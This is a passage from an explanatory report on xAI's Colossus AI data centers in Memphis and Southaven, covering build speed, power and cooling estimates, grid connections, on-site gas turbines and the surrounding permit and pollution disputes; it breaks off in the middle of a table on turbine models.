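# Fast private AI clusters and air permits: xAI's Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

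## Background: the Colossus clusters, their owner and the agencies involved

Colossus is a pair of AI data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk launched in 2023, brought the first online in 2024 after reportedly building it in 122 days. The second followed in 2025 and now has about four times the computing capacity of the first. The company trains its Grok chatbot in Memphis and sells computing capacity to other firms. Neither site could get enough grid power on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them before any air permit covered them. Residents and environmental groups have objected since 2024. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued over the turbines that power the second site, and the case is still before a federal court in Mississippi.

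### What a frontier cluster is, and why electricity limits it

A frontier cluster is a set of AI chips, networked to work as one machine, that is large enough to train the most capable models of its time. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Training splits one very large calculation across all the chips, which have to exchange results constantly, so developers want hundreds of thousands of them close together.

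The standard for a large enough cluster changes within months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total computing speed. On its list of record holders, the largest data center had about 490,000 H100-equivalents in late February 2026 and 760,000 by the end of May, and Colossus 2 was projected to take the record in July with 1.1 million. Colossus 1 had 100,000 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which made it one of the largest clusters in the world at the time.

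Each GPU can draw several hundred watts under heavy load. Nearly all of that becomes heat, and the building uses more electricity to remove it. Engineers measure the total in megawatts (a million watts) and, lately, in gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* equates 1,775 megawatts with the needs of more than 1.4 million homes, or roughly 800 homes per megawatt. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

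The computing equipment at Colossus 1 can draw an estimated 340 megawatts, and the equipment at Colossus 2 an estimated 946. In November 2026, this made Colossus 2 the second-largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, behind the 1,037-megawatt campus that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. These figures exclude cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so Colossus 2 would need a little over 1.2 gigawatts.

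SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, puts the two sites together at 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for early April add up to 830 megawatts. SpaceX multiplies the number of installed GPUs, running or not, by their rated power draw, while Epoch AI works largely from the cooling equipment visible from above. Chips that were installed but not yet in use would explain some of the gap.

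Electricity limits how quickly an AI data center can open. A company with enough money can buy chips and refit a warehouse in months, but substations, transmission lines and conventional power plants usually take years. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Scientific American cites, estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. For a site the size of Colossus 2, a year's delay would mean losing roughly $10 billion in revenue. On-site power, meaning electricity that a data center generates at or near its own premises, is a way to avoid the wait.

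### The owner and the tenants

xAI started in July 2023 with the stated mission to "understand the universe", as Michigan Public (2024) reported when the Memphis project was new. It bought X, the social network, in March 2025. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, then acquired xAI with effect from 2 February 2026, in a deal that the trade site Baxtel reports as valuing the combined business at $1.25 trillion. Since then xAI has also gone by the name SpaceXAI. In June 2026 SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $75 billion. Musk kept voting control, so the change of ownership did not change who was in charge.

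MZX Tech, a SpaceX subsidiary named in Mississippi's official papers, owns the turbine site that supplies Colossus 2. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with the state about how long the turbines could stay.

xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok but no longer uses it for that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with xAI, agreed in May 2026 to take all of the site's computing capacity: more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user. What Anthropic leases is the use of the machines. The chips still belong to xAI, and the SpaceX filing, in a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes, describes the contracts as cloud services agreements.

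Those contracts cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total, which is far from certain because either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Scientific American puts the deal at about 325,000 GPUs. If 220,000 of them are at Colossus 1, roughly 100,000 must be at Colossus 2.

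Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, xAI and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, as the users of Colossus 2. xAI was training its Grok 5 model there in May 2026. Cursor became an outside customer in April, and in June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, adds a fourth user, the startup Reflection AI, from late June. The turbines in Mississippi have therefore been powering the work of several AI developers, including at least one direct rival of the company that installed them.

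The leasing business has grown fast. SpaceX's AI division, which includes these leases along with Grok and X, took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The third-quarter figure was more than the company earned from its Starlink satellite internet service.

### Three sites and a state line

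Colossus 1 is in a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in southwest Memphis. The surrounding industrial park, near the Mississippi River, has a rail yard, a steel mill and a large gas-fired power station, the Allen plant. Colossus 2 is farther southeast, in the Whitehaven district, just north of the Mississippi state line. Its main power supply is the Southaven plant, which burns gas just south of the line, at 2875 Stanton Road South in the city of Southaven, and sends the electricity into Tennessee.

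Sources use the name Colossus 2 inconsistently. SpaceX's filing uses "COLOSSUS II" for data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, and some press accounts place Colossus 2 in Mississippi. The data center now running under that name is in Whitehaven. In Southaven, xAI has the turbines and an 810,000-square-foot warehouse that it bought for a third data center, Macrohardrr. In July 2026, Musk announced a fourth, Minihard, for Memphis.

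People live close to both Colossus sites. Freed slaves founded Boxtown, a neighborhood near Colossus 1, in 1863, according to *The Mississippi Colossus* (Cardoso Llach, 2025). The districts around that site are predominantly Black and were surrounded by industry long before xAI arrived. About 94% of Tennessee residents within five miles of the Colossus 2 turbines are Black, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). That figure leaves out Mississippi, where the plant stands. The nearest streets there include Colonial Hills, a mixed-income neighborhood of Southaven. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, said in a statement carried by Oil & Gas Watch that the closest families live half a mile from the turbines. A residents' coalition has counted at least 10 schools, three daycares and 27 churches within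 two miles.

Air quality in the area was already poor before xAI arrived. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The American Lung Association gave both Shelby County, which contains Memphis, and DeSoto County, which contains Southaven, an F for their number of high-ozone days in 2022 to 2024. Colossus 1 started up only in the second half of 2024 and the Southaven turbines a year later, so Shelby County's grade mostly reflects earlier conditions and provides little evidence of how much pollution the turbines added.

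### The agencies

State and local authorities handle most air permitting in the United States under federal law, so Memphis and Southaven, which are in different states, have different regulators. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department decides whether a new source of air pollution gets a permit. In Southaven, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) and a state permit board share that job, and MDEQ also enforces the state's air rules. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the national rules and can enforce them itself when a state or county does not.

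Two more bodies control the supply of grid power. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned utility that Congress created in 1933. It generates electricity, runs the high-voltage lines for a seven-state region, and must approve very large new customers. Memphis Light, Gas and Water is the city's utility, which buys TVA's electricity and delivers it locally, so a data center in Memphis applies to it for a connection. Memphis is TVA's largest customer. The two utilities can refuse or delay a connection, but they do not license turbines that a customer installs for itself. None of the five bodies is responsible for deciding whether, or how fast, anyone may build a cluster for training AI.

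### A short chronology

- June 2024: xAI's plan for Memphis becomes public. Epoch AI dates the first construction to 24 April, and by early September the first 100,000 H100-equivalents are online. Before the year is out the site relies on temporary gas turbines.
- March 2025: xAI buys the Whitehaven site for Colossus 2, according to the industry directory Data Center Map.
- July 2025: The Shelby County Health Department approves a permit for 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1.
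- October 2025: The first part of Colossus 2 comes online with power from Southaven, on Epoch AI's reading of satellite images and company statements. Musk announces the site as live only in mid-January 2026, and some accounts give that as its starting date.
- January to April 2026: The EPA states that temporary turbines above federal emissions thresholds may still need permits. SpaceX acquires xAI. The NAACP gives notice of a lawsuit in February and files it in April.
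- June 2026: SpaceX goes public. Days later the US Department of Justice moves to join the lawsuit on xAI's side.
- July 2026: MDEQ counts 69 temporary turbines at Southaven. On 30 July the state and MZX Tech agree that 13 of them, the first to near a 12-month limit, may run until the end of the year.
- 30 October 2026: Judge Debra Brown refuses to dismiss the NAACP's suit. The ruling does not settle whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes, relaying CNBC and TechCrunch.
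- 29 November 2026: Musk announces a 500-kilovolt connection between Colossus 2 and the TVA grid, worth almost a gigawatt. TVA welcomes SpaceX publicly, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) finds that the utility has given no figure for the power and no date.

The grid connection comes more than a year after Colossus 2 started running on turbines. The Clean Air Act and all five agencies were in place long before xAI arrived in Memphis, and the dispute over the Memphis turbines had been public for a year by the time the Southaven ones started. How, then, did construction get ahead of oversight at both sites?

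## How the two clusters were built, and how fast

Colossus 1 had been running for ten months when the Shelby County Health Department approved a permit for its turbines. xAI had needed only about four months to get the first 100,000 chips working. Regulators have little time to react to a build that short, so its actual length matters. The figures in circulation (122, 92, 91, 64 and 19 days) start and stop at different events, and some of them leave out months of work. Measured between the same two events, the second cluster took longer than the first.

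### From an empty factory to 200,000 chips

xAI began with a building that was already there. Electrolux opened its Memphis appliance factory in 2012 and closed it in 2020, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a post on a data center contractor's blog. The factory had plenty of floor space and 15 megawatts of industrial power, about a ninth of what the first 100,000 chips would need. Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for building a data center.

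Nvidia supplied the H100 GPUs, and Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers. Each server holds eight GPUs, so the first cluster needed about 12,500 servers. SpaceX puts the power of that cluster at approximately 130 megawatts. That is about 10 kilowatts per server, roughly the output of seven household space heaters.

Air carries heat away poorly when thousands of servers stand close together, so xAI cooled them with liquid. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, and equipment outside the building releases the heat. At first, much of that equipment was air-cooled chillers, packaged units that work like very large air conditioners and that xAI could get running quickly. Epoch AI's satellite record shows permanent cooling towers replacing them a year later, from September 2025, and by February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers.

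Building the network was the other large job. The chips depend on each other's results during training, so a slow link anywhere holds up the whole machine. xAI's own account of the project, *Our gigafactory of compute*, lists a network bandwidth of 2.8 terabits per second for each server. That is 350 gigabits per second for each of the 100,000 GPUs, several hundred times the speed of a fast home internet connection.

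A conventional project does much of this work in sequence, starting with the building, then power and cooling, then servers. xAI worked on all of these at the same time. The risk is that a late delivery for one part leaves expensive equipment idle in the others.

xAI then doubled the cluster from 100,000 chips to 200,000. Epoch AI dates the 200,000th chip to 17 February 2025 and counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 newer H200s. xAI's page lists 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 GPUs in another. xAI had added another 30,000 next-generation chips by July 2025, and Colossus 1 has not grown since.

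### What the 122 days and the 19 days measure

Over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, Musk announced that Colossus was online and wrote, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (Fortune, 2024). Counting back 122 days gives a start in the first days of May, which agrees with xAI's own timeline. Satellite images show a new road on the site on 24 April, which would make it 131 days, close enough to support the start date independently. The end date has less independent support, because Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 chips for 2 September matches Musk's announcement and probably depends on it.

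Neither count includes the time xAI spent finding the factory and ordering the chips, let alone the time Electrolux spent putting up the building.

The 19 days are part of the 122. Nvidia, which supplied the networking equipment as well as the chips, explained in October 2024 that the figure runs from the arrival of the first rack on the floor to the start of training. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July, six weeks before he declared the cluster finished, which is probably why measuredai dates the opening of Colossus 1 to July. Only part of the cluster can have been running by then, since Epoch AI estimates that it had 25,000 chips and 35 megawatts even on 11 August. The 19 days therefore don't cover building the data center or installing all 100,000 chips. On Epoch AI's dates, the remaining 75,000 chips came online in the three weeks before Labor Day.

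xAI says that the doubling took 92 days and that the whole project took 276 days from groundbreaking. The first 122 days and the next 92 make 214, which leaves 62 days unexplained. If the second 100,000 chips were complete in February 2025, the clock for the doubling must have started around the beginning of November, two months after the first 100,000 were running. Without that gap removed, the doubling took closer to five and a half months than to three.

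### Colossus 2, from a warehouse to a gigawatt

For the second cluster, xAI again bought a finished building, a warehouse of about a million square feet dating from 2023, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) date the purchase to 7 March 2025 in *xAI's Colossus 2*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The deal also included two neighboring sites with 100 acres of land. Epoch AI had already seen land being cleared next to the warehouse on 28 February.

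By 22 August, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers beside the building, which together could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips. The firm based its headline that xAI went from zero to 200 megawatts in six months on this installed cooling capacity. On 8 September Epoch AI counted 121 chillers but still put the site's computing capacity at zero, because xAI had not fully connected the turbines in Southaven. The next images, from 19 October, show the turbines connected, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to that day.

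SpaceX's share prospectus gives a much shorter time. It states that xAI brought the first Colossus 2 cluster online in 91 days, "even faster" than Colossus 1, and a second cluster with the same number of chips in 64 days. It does not state when either period began. Ninety-one days before 19 October is 20 July, and a post by Musk showed some racks already in the building that month. The 91 days most likely run from the arrival of the racks to a working cluster and leave out more than four months of earlier site work.

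A fairer comparison measures both projects from the first visible work on the site. By that measure, Colossus 1 took 131 days and the first part of Colossus 2 took 233. The second project was also larger, with an estimated 239 megawatts of computing equipment compared with 139. In both cases xAI added about one megawatt a day, which is very fast, but these dates don't show that the company got faster with practice.

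Colossus 2 grew faster once the site was running. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of its growth. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | 0 | 0 | Land clearing begins |
| 19 October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | First cluster, about 110,000 GB200 chips |
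| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | Second cluster, 110,000 GB300 chips |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | At least 220,000 more GB300 chips |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | Third building |

The June figure, which Epoch AI still gave in its August 2026 update, is based partly on what SpaceX reported. SpaceX's numbers for the three expansions add up to about 830 megawatts of server power, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment to reach 946. The third expansion was still only planned when SpaceX published those numbers, so Epoch AI checked the total against the equipment it could see. The cooling equipment would support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the turbines about 900. Both are a little lower than 946, but close enough to make it likely that xAI completed the expansion. The number of chips is less certain. SpaceX's figures imply about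 440,000, while Cleanview gives roughly 550,000.

### The gigawatt announcement of January 2026

On 17 January 2026 Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational, in a post reproduced by the hardware site 3DTested. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the site, Tom's Hardware reported.

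A data center cannot run a gigawatt of chips on 350 megawatts of cooling, because the chips would overheat within minutes. The power supply was also too small. Colossus 2 had no grid connection, and Cleanview counted 27 turbines with a combined 495 megawatts at Southaven in late 2025. Epoch AI's build log for mid-January lists only the first cluster as running, at 239 megawatts. Musk's one-gigawatt figure was at least twice as high as any of these measures, and about four times as high as the one for computing equipment.

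Musk was wrong mainly about the timing. The site passed a gigawatt in June, counting 946 megawatts of IT power plus cooling. Musk said the upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts would come in April 2026, but Epoch AI expects it in February 2027. Epoch AI was also too optimistic about the first gigawatt, though by less. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt of total power in February 2026. After Musk's post it moved the date to May, which turned out to be about right.

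Some press reports were even less accurate. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported in September 2025, citing SemiAnalysis, that xAI had secured enough power to deploy more than a gigawatt that quarter. According to the SemiAnalysis article, the main turbine supplier expected to have 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

SpaceX's prospectus repeats the claim in a different form, that xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". This claim relies on the combined 1.0 gigawatt of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centers several miles apart. They count as one cluster only if xAI trains single models across both, and the prospectus contains no evidence that it does.

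### How cooling equipment reveals power use

Epoch AI's reply to Musk relied on a simple physical fact. A large AI data center has to release its heat outdoors, where a satellite can see the equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the size of the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, converts these measurements into the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas then give the power:

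IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

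For a Google data center in Omaha, the model's estimate closely matches one based on a permit document. The site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit document lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of three gallons per minute to one ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts to the ton, that comes to about 212 megawatts.

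Such agreement is unusual. The same type of chiller can remove up to twice as much heat, or half as much, depending on its fan speed. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of other available figures. This range is probably too narrow for a new site, because Epoch AI had adjusted its estimation model using the same comparisons. It gives a wider range for general use, estimating that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the published number 80% of the time.

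A factor of 1.4 in either direction puts the January 2026 figure of 350 megawatts between 250 and 490. Even a factor of two raises the upper end only to 700. The method was too imprecise to determine whether Colossus 2 was at 300 or 400 megawatts that month, but it could easily rule out a gigawatt.

A larger risk is mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had applied the formula for cooling towers to air-cooled condensers. The method also shows only what a site could support. In September 2025 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents because xAI was swapping chillers for cooling towers, then restored the original figure in November. xAI may have switched off a quarter of the site's computing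 capacity for those weeks, or it may have had cooling that the images did not show.

Dates are uncertain too. Free low-resolution images arrive every few days, but images sharp enough to show individual fans are sporadic. Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2 has five of them for a period of about 16 months. A cluster first recorded in April may have started operating in February.

### How other builders compare

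Epoch AI compares building speeds over two intervals, from the first visible clearing or construction to the first sign of operation, and from then to one gigawatt of total facility power. In November 2025, it put the combined time at 1 to 3.6 years across the sites it tracked, based partly on measurements and partly on forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. The site actually took between 13 and 15.5 months, which is still near the fast end of the range. The exact time is uncertain because the site crossed a gigawatt between the April and June images.

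Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's flagship site in Texas, is the closest comparison. The developer Crusoe builds it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), about when work on Colossus 1 began. The site had 0.6 gigawatts in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected the full 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter, more than two years after the start. SemiAnalysis compares six months for the first 200 megawatts of Colossus 2, measured until the chillers were in place, with 15 months in Abilene. Measured until the chips started working, Colossus 2 took seven and a half months, which was still about twice as fast as Abilene.

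Building a site quickly does not necessarily make it the largest. The next table combines Epoch AI's history of the largest sites with its current ranking, both measured in H100-equivalents.

| Site | First capacity on record | End of May 2026 | Current ranking | IT power now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 (October 2025) | 556,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 130,000 (September 2025) | 510,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
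| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 (June 2025) | 690,000 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 (October 2025) | 370,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | 92,000 (October 2025) | 760,000 | outside the top five | outside the top five |

(Meta's May figure would have earned Prometheus a place in the current top five, so Epoch AI has probably revised its estimate or redrawn the site's boundaries.)

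When Colossus 2 opened, it was smaller than both New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta. Colossus 1 had lost the record for single-site capacity to New Carlisle in June 2025, and for the next year the record moved between Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The record has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, so a builder that takes two years has to aim for about ten times the capacity of the site that holds the record when construction starts. xAI built faster, so it could start later and still catch up.

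xAI was also not clearly the first to reach a gigawatt. If New Carlisle's power grew in step with its computing capacity, it had about 875 megawatts of IT power in late March 2026. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance for a cloud company's overhead brings the total to slightly over a gigawatt. Colossus 2 had about half its present equipment at the time. However, New Carlisle's estimated margin over a gigawatt is well within the method's error.

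Meta has tried to put up its data center buildings faster. The first five in New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years each, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Mark Zuckerberg then had the company put chips in large tents of about 125,000 square feet each, which cut the building time in half. City permits show that work on five tents started between April and June 2026, and satellite images show all five standing. Prometheus, which includes the New Albany site, had reached about 490,000 H100-equivalents before April, so if those dates are right, the tents can explain only its later growth.

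### Where xAI's lead came from

SpaceX compares its build times of 122 and 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. But xAI started with an existing building at both sites.

The time saved by using existing buildings can be estimated from a rule that Epoch AI uses for other builders. It assumes 150 days from a finished roof to the start of operation, the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. xAI started with finished roofs and took 131 days from first site work at Colossus 1 and 233 at the larger Colossus 2, so it was only a little faster than normal in the first case and slower in the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI, because a purpose-built data center comes with provision for heavy power and cooling, which the factory and the warehouse lacked. Even so,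 the existing buildings are enough to explain most of the 20-month difference between xAI's time at Colossus 1 and the 24 months it says it was told to expect.

Power set the opening date of Colossus 2. The chillers were in place in August 2025, but the chips didn't start running until October, when the turbines were connected. SpaceX states that xAI brought both sites online almost entirely with on-site power. How much time this saved depends on the alternative. Cleanview's founder Michael Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, calculates that the first cluster would have opened in 2031 if Musk had built it in Virginia and waited for a grid connection, which can take seven years there. In Memphis, Colossus 1 was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid by May 2025, enough for the first 100,000 chips, so on-site power saved at most about eight months. Colossus 2 still had no grid supply in May 2026,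 by which time on-site power had saved it about seven months. Musk announced a connection only that November.

Building the clusters required heavy capital spending. In what is now SpaceX's AI division, it rose from $463 million in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, and was $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could all afford as much, but xAI may have built more for its money. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the SpaceX prospectus put the construction cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX deleted the figure before publication and kept only the statement that its costs were considerably lower than the benchmark.

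xAI did stand out for its willingness to spend before its funding was certain. In September 2025, when the cooling for Colossus 2 was already in place, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues were still asking whether xAI could afford the chips, since it had almost no revenue from outside Musk's own companies. A board that answered to many shareholders might have waited for the funding.

Musk could also move resources between his companies. An Nvidia memo, reported by CNBC and quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes him redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X. The memo does not prove that those chips ended up in Memphis, but few other executives could have given the order. A similar decision in Abilene would involve at least three companies. The evidence for this part of xAI's lead is the weakest. It consists mostly of xAI's description of itself, such as its statement that it "questioned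 everything" and removed whatever was unnecessary. No comparison separates the effect of Musk's authority from that of the buildings and the turbines. Meta's use of tents suggests that a founder in firm control can make a large company hurry too.

### What a year is worth

Cleanview's estimate that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt comes largely from one contract. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of GPU capacity in New Jersey, which works out to $11.6 million a year per megawatt.

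Other estimates are higher. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* finds $9 million to $25 million per megawatt a year in public disclosures. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is probably above that range. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, and if Scientific American's count of 325,000 GPUs is right, the chips need around 530 megawatts, which makes about $28 million per megawatt. SemiAnalysis estimates up to $100 million, but that is the revenue of a company that sells AI models' answers to users. The lower figures are rents for the machines, and AI developers hope to earn more than they pay in rent.

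A 500-megawatt site that opens one year early takes in an extra $5 billion to $6 billion at Cleanview's rate. Its servers cost about $13 billion at Epoch AI's typical price of $26 billion per gigawatt. If they stay useful for five years, each year they sit without power wastes $2.6 billion of their value. SemiAnalysis estimates that a power plant for a one-gigawatt site without a grid connection costs about $5 billion. A plant for this site would therefore cost about $2.5 billion, which is roughly half a year of revenue and slightly less than the server value lost in a year of delay.

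The calculation is limited because it uses revenue rather than profit, and because a company that can delay its chip order along with its building postpones most of the income rather than losing it. The case for hurrying is strongest when the chips are already on order or in storage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it had nowhere to plug in.

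xAI's first outside customer at Colossus 2 arrived in April 2026, more than a year and a half after Colossus 1 opened, and the AI division lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. In 2024 the company was hurrying to train Grok, which was behind its competitors, but there is no published estimate of what that speed was worth. xAI was already building first by the time rents made it profitable to do so. Modo Energy estimates that generating power on site costs a developer more than buying it from the grid, but that the difference is only 2% to 6% of revenue. On the 500-megawatt site that is $100 million to $360 million a year, compared with $5 billion or more from opening a year sooner.

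## How gas turbines and batteries replaced a grid connection

The first large grid supply reached Colossus 1 eleven months after the project became public, and Colossus 2 ran for more than a year without one. In the meantime, xAI built its own power system from gas turbines, transformers and batteries.

### Why a large load waits for the grid

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and a network has to stay within its limits even when one of its lines or transformers fails. Before a utility connects a very large customer, its engineers therefore model how the new load would affect other customers' supply. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) treats 5 megawatts or more as a large load. Both MLGW and TVA require a system impact study for such customers, at the customer's expense (MLGW, 2025). A second study determines what equipment the connection needs. That usually means a new substation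 to lower the transmission lines' high voltage to a level the site can use, and sometimes stronger lines. Above 100 megawatts, TVA's policy also requires a board vote, according to the Memphis Flyer.

The utilities have little freedom to refuse service. MLGW's general counsel, Sink (2024), wrote to TVA's board that the law forbids MLGW to withhold service that a customer can reasonably demand. LPM (2024) reported that Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, described a similar duty. Lyash said TVA's answer "will always be yes", but that it can decide when and on what conditions.

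### The Memphis connection

xAI asked for 150 megawatts at the former Electrolux factory. The substation next door could supply 8 at first, according to Data Center Dynamics, about half of the 15 megawatts that Introl gives for the factory. MLGW planned to raise this to 50 megawatts by 1 August 2024, at a cost that WREG, a Memphis television station, put at $760,000. (Data Center Dynamics reported that taxpayers would bear this cost, while MLGW maintained that xAI was paying for all upgrades.)

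The other 100 megawatts required larger construction work. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* lists a new substation beside the factory and $1.7 million of improvements to a 161-kilovolt transmission line. xAI chose to build the substation itself, for about $24 million. It also had to join a demand response program, which requires customers to use less power when the grid is short of it.

Local Memphis reported that TVA's board approved the 150 megawatts on 7 November 2024. Two months later, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council that xAI's first block of power was still waiting for the substation to be ready and that a request for another 150 megawatts was under review. Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty...* that xAI had by then announced an expansion to a million GPUs without giving the utility any formal details. McGowen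 attributed the limit to physics rather than politics.

The new substation went live on 1 May 2025. xAI could then draw 142 megawatts through it and 8 through the old one. The connection took eleven months, which is quick for its size.

The second block took longer. MLGW expected to deliver it through another substation by December 2025 if TVA agreed, but TVA's board authorized it only in February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants amid rising power demand*. The board had lacked a quorum until four new members took office on 12 January, according to Power 107's *TVA to keep two coal-fired power plants operating indefinitely*. That may explain some of the delay. Six months after the vote, MLGW was still supplying less than 160 megawatts to xAI's two Memphis campuses combined, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited by Voltgrid News.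 Most or all of the second block had therefore not yet reached Colossus 1.

xAI caused some of its own wait for grid power at Colossus 2, because it started building before it had submitted a final request. Two months after the company bought the warehouse, MLGW still had no final request and so had not begun a study. xAI had first mentioned 260 megawatts, and later discussions ranged up to 1.1 gigawatts. According to a notice from MLGW (2025), dated 22 July, the supply to the site was about half a megawatt.

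### From the gas main to the chips

MLGW could not supply 150 megawatts of electricity in the summer of 2024, but it could deliver enough gas to generate that much. A 16-inch gas main already ran along Paul R. Lowry Road, and xAI paid for an 8-inch branch from it. xAI buys its gas from third parties and, according to MLGW (2024), has a firm transmission agreement, which reserves space for that gas in the utility's pipeline.

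The gas feeds a turbine, which works much like a jet engine. A compressor forces air into a chamber where the gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive both the compressor and a generator. One of the main models in Memphis was the SMT-130, the portable version of a turbine that Solar Turbines also sells for permanent installation. Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), a letter to the county from a coalition of local groups, cites the model's datasheet, which lists an output of 16 megawatts and fuel use of 9,630 British thermal units per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 of those units, so the machine turns about 35% of the energy in the gas into electricity, and the rest leaves as heat. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine and can be about 1.5 times as efficient, according to Scientific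 American, but it takes much longer to build.

Transformers near the turbines raise the voltage, which lowers the current so that the cables lose less energy. Medium-voltage lines, typically between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of volts, carry the power to the data center. There, more transformers lower the voltage for the servers.

At Colossus 1, the turbines and the chips share a site. For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile from the data center, across the state line on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute that choice to opposition in Memphis. Gas supply was also an obstacle, because in May 2025 the Whitehaven warehouse had only a small domestic gas line and MLGW was still studying whether it could supply more.

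xAI used machines of very different sizes. The numbers of SMT-130s and Titan 350s in September 2025 come from Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt 'AI factory' goal* (2025).

| Unit | Output | Early use | Units needed for 150 MW, without spares |
|---|---|---|---|
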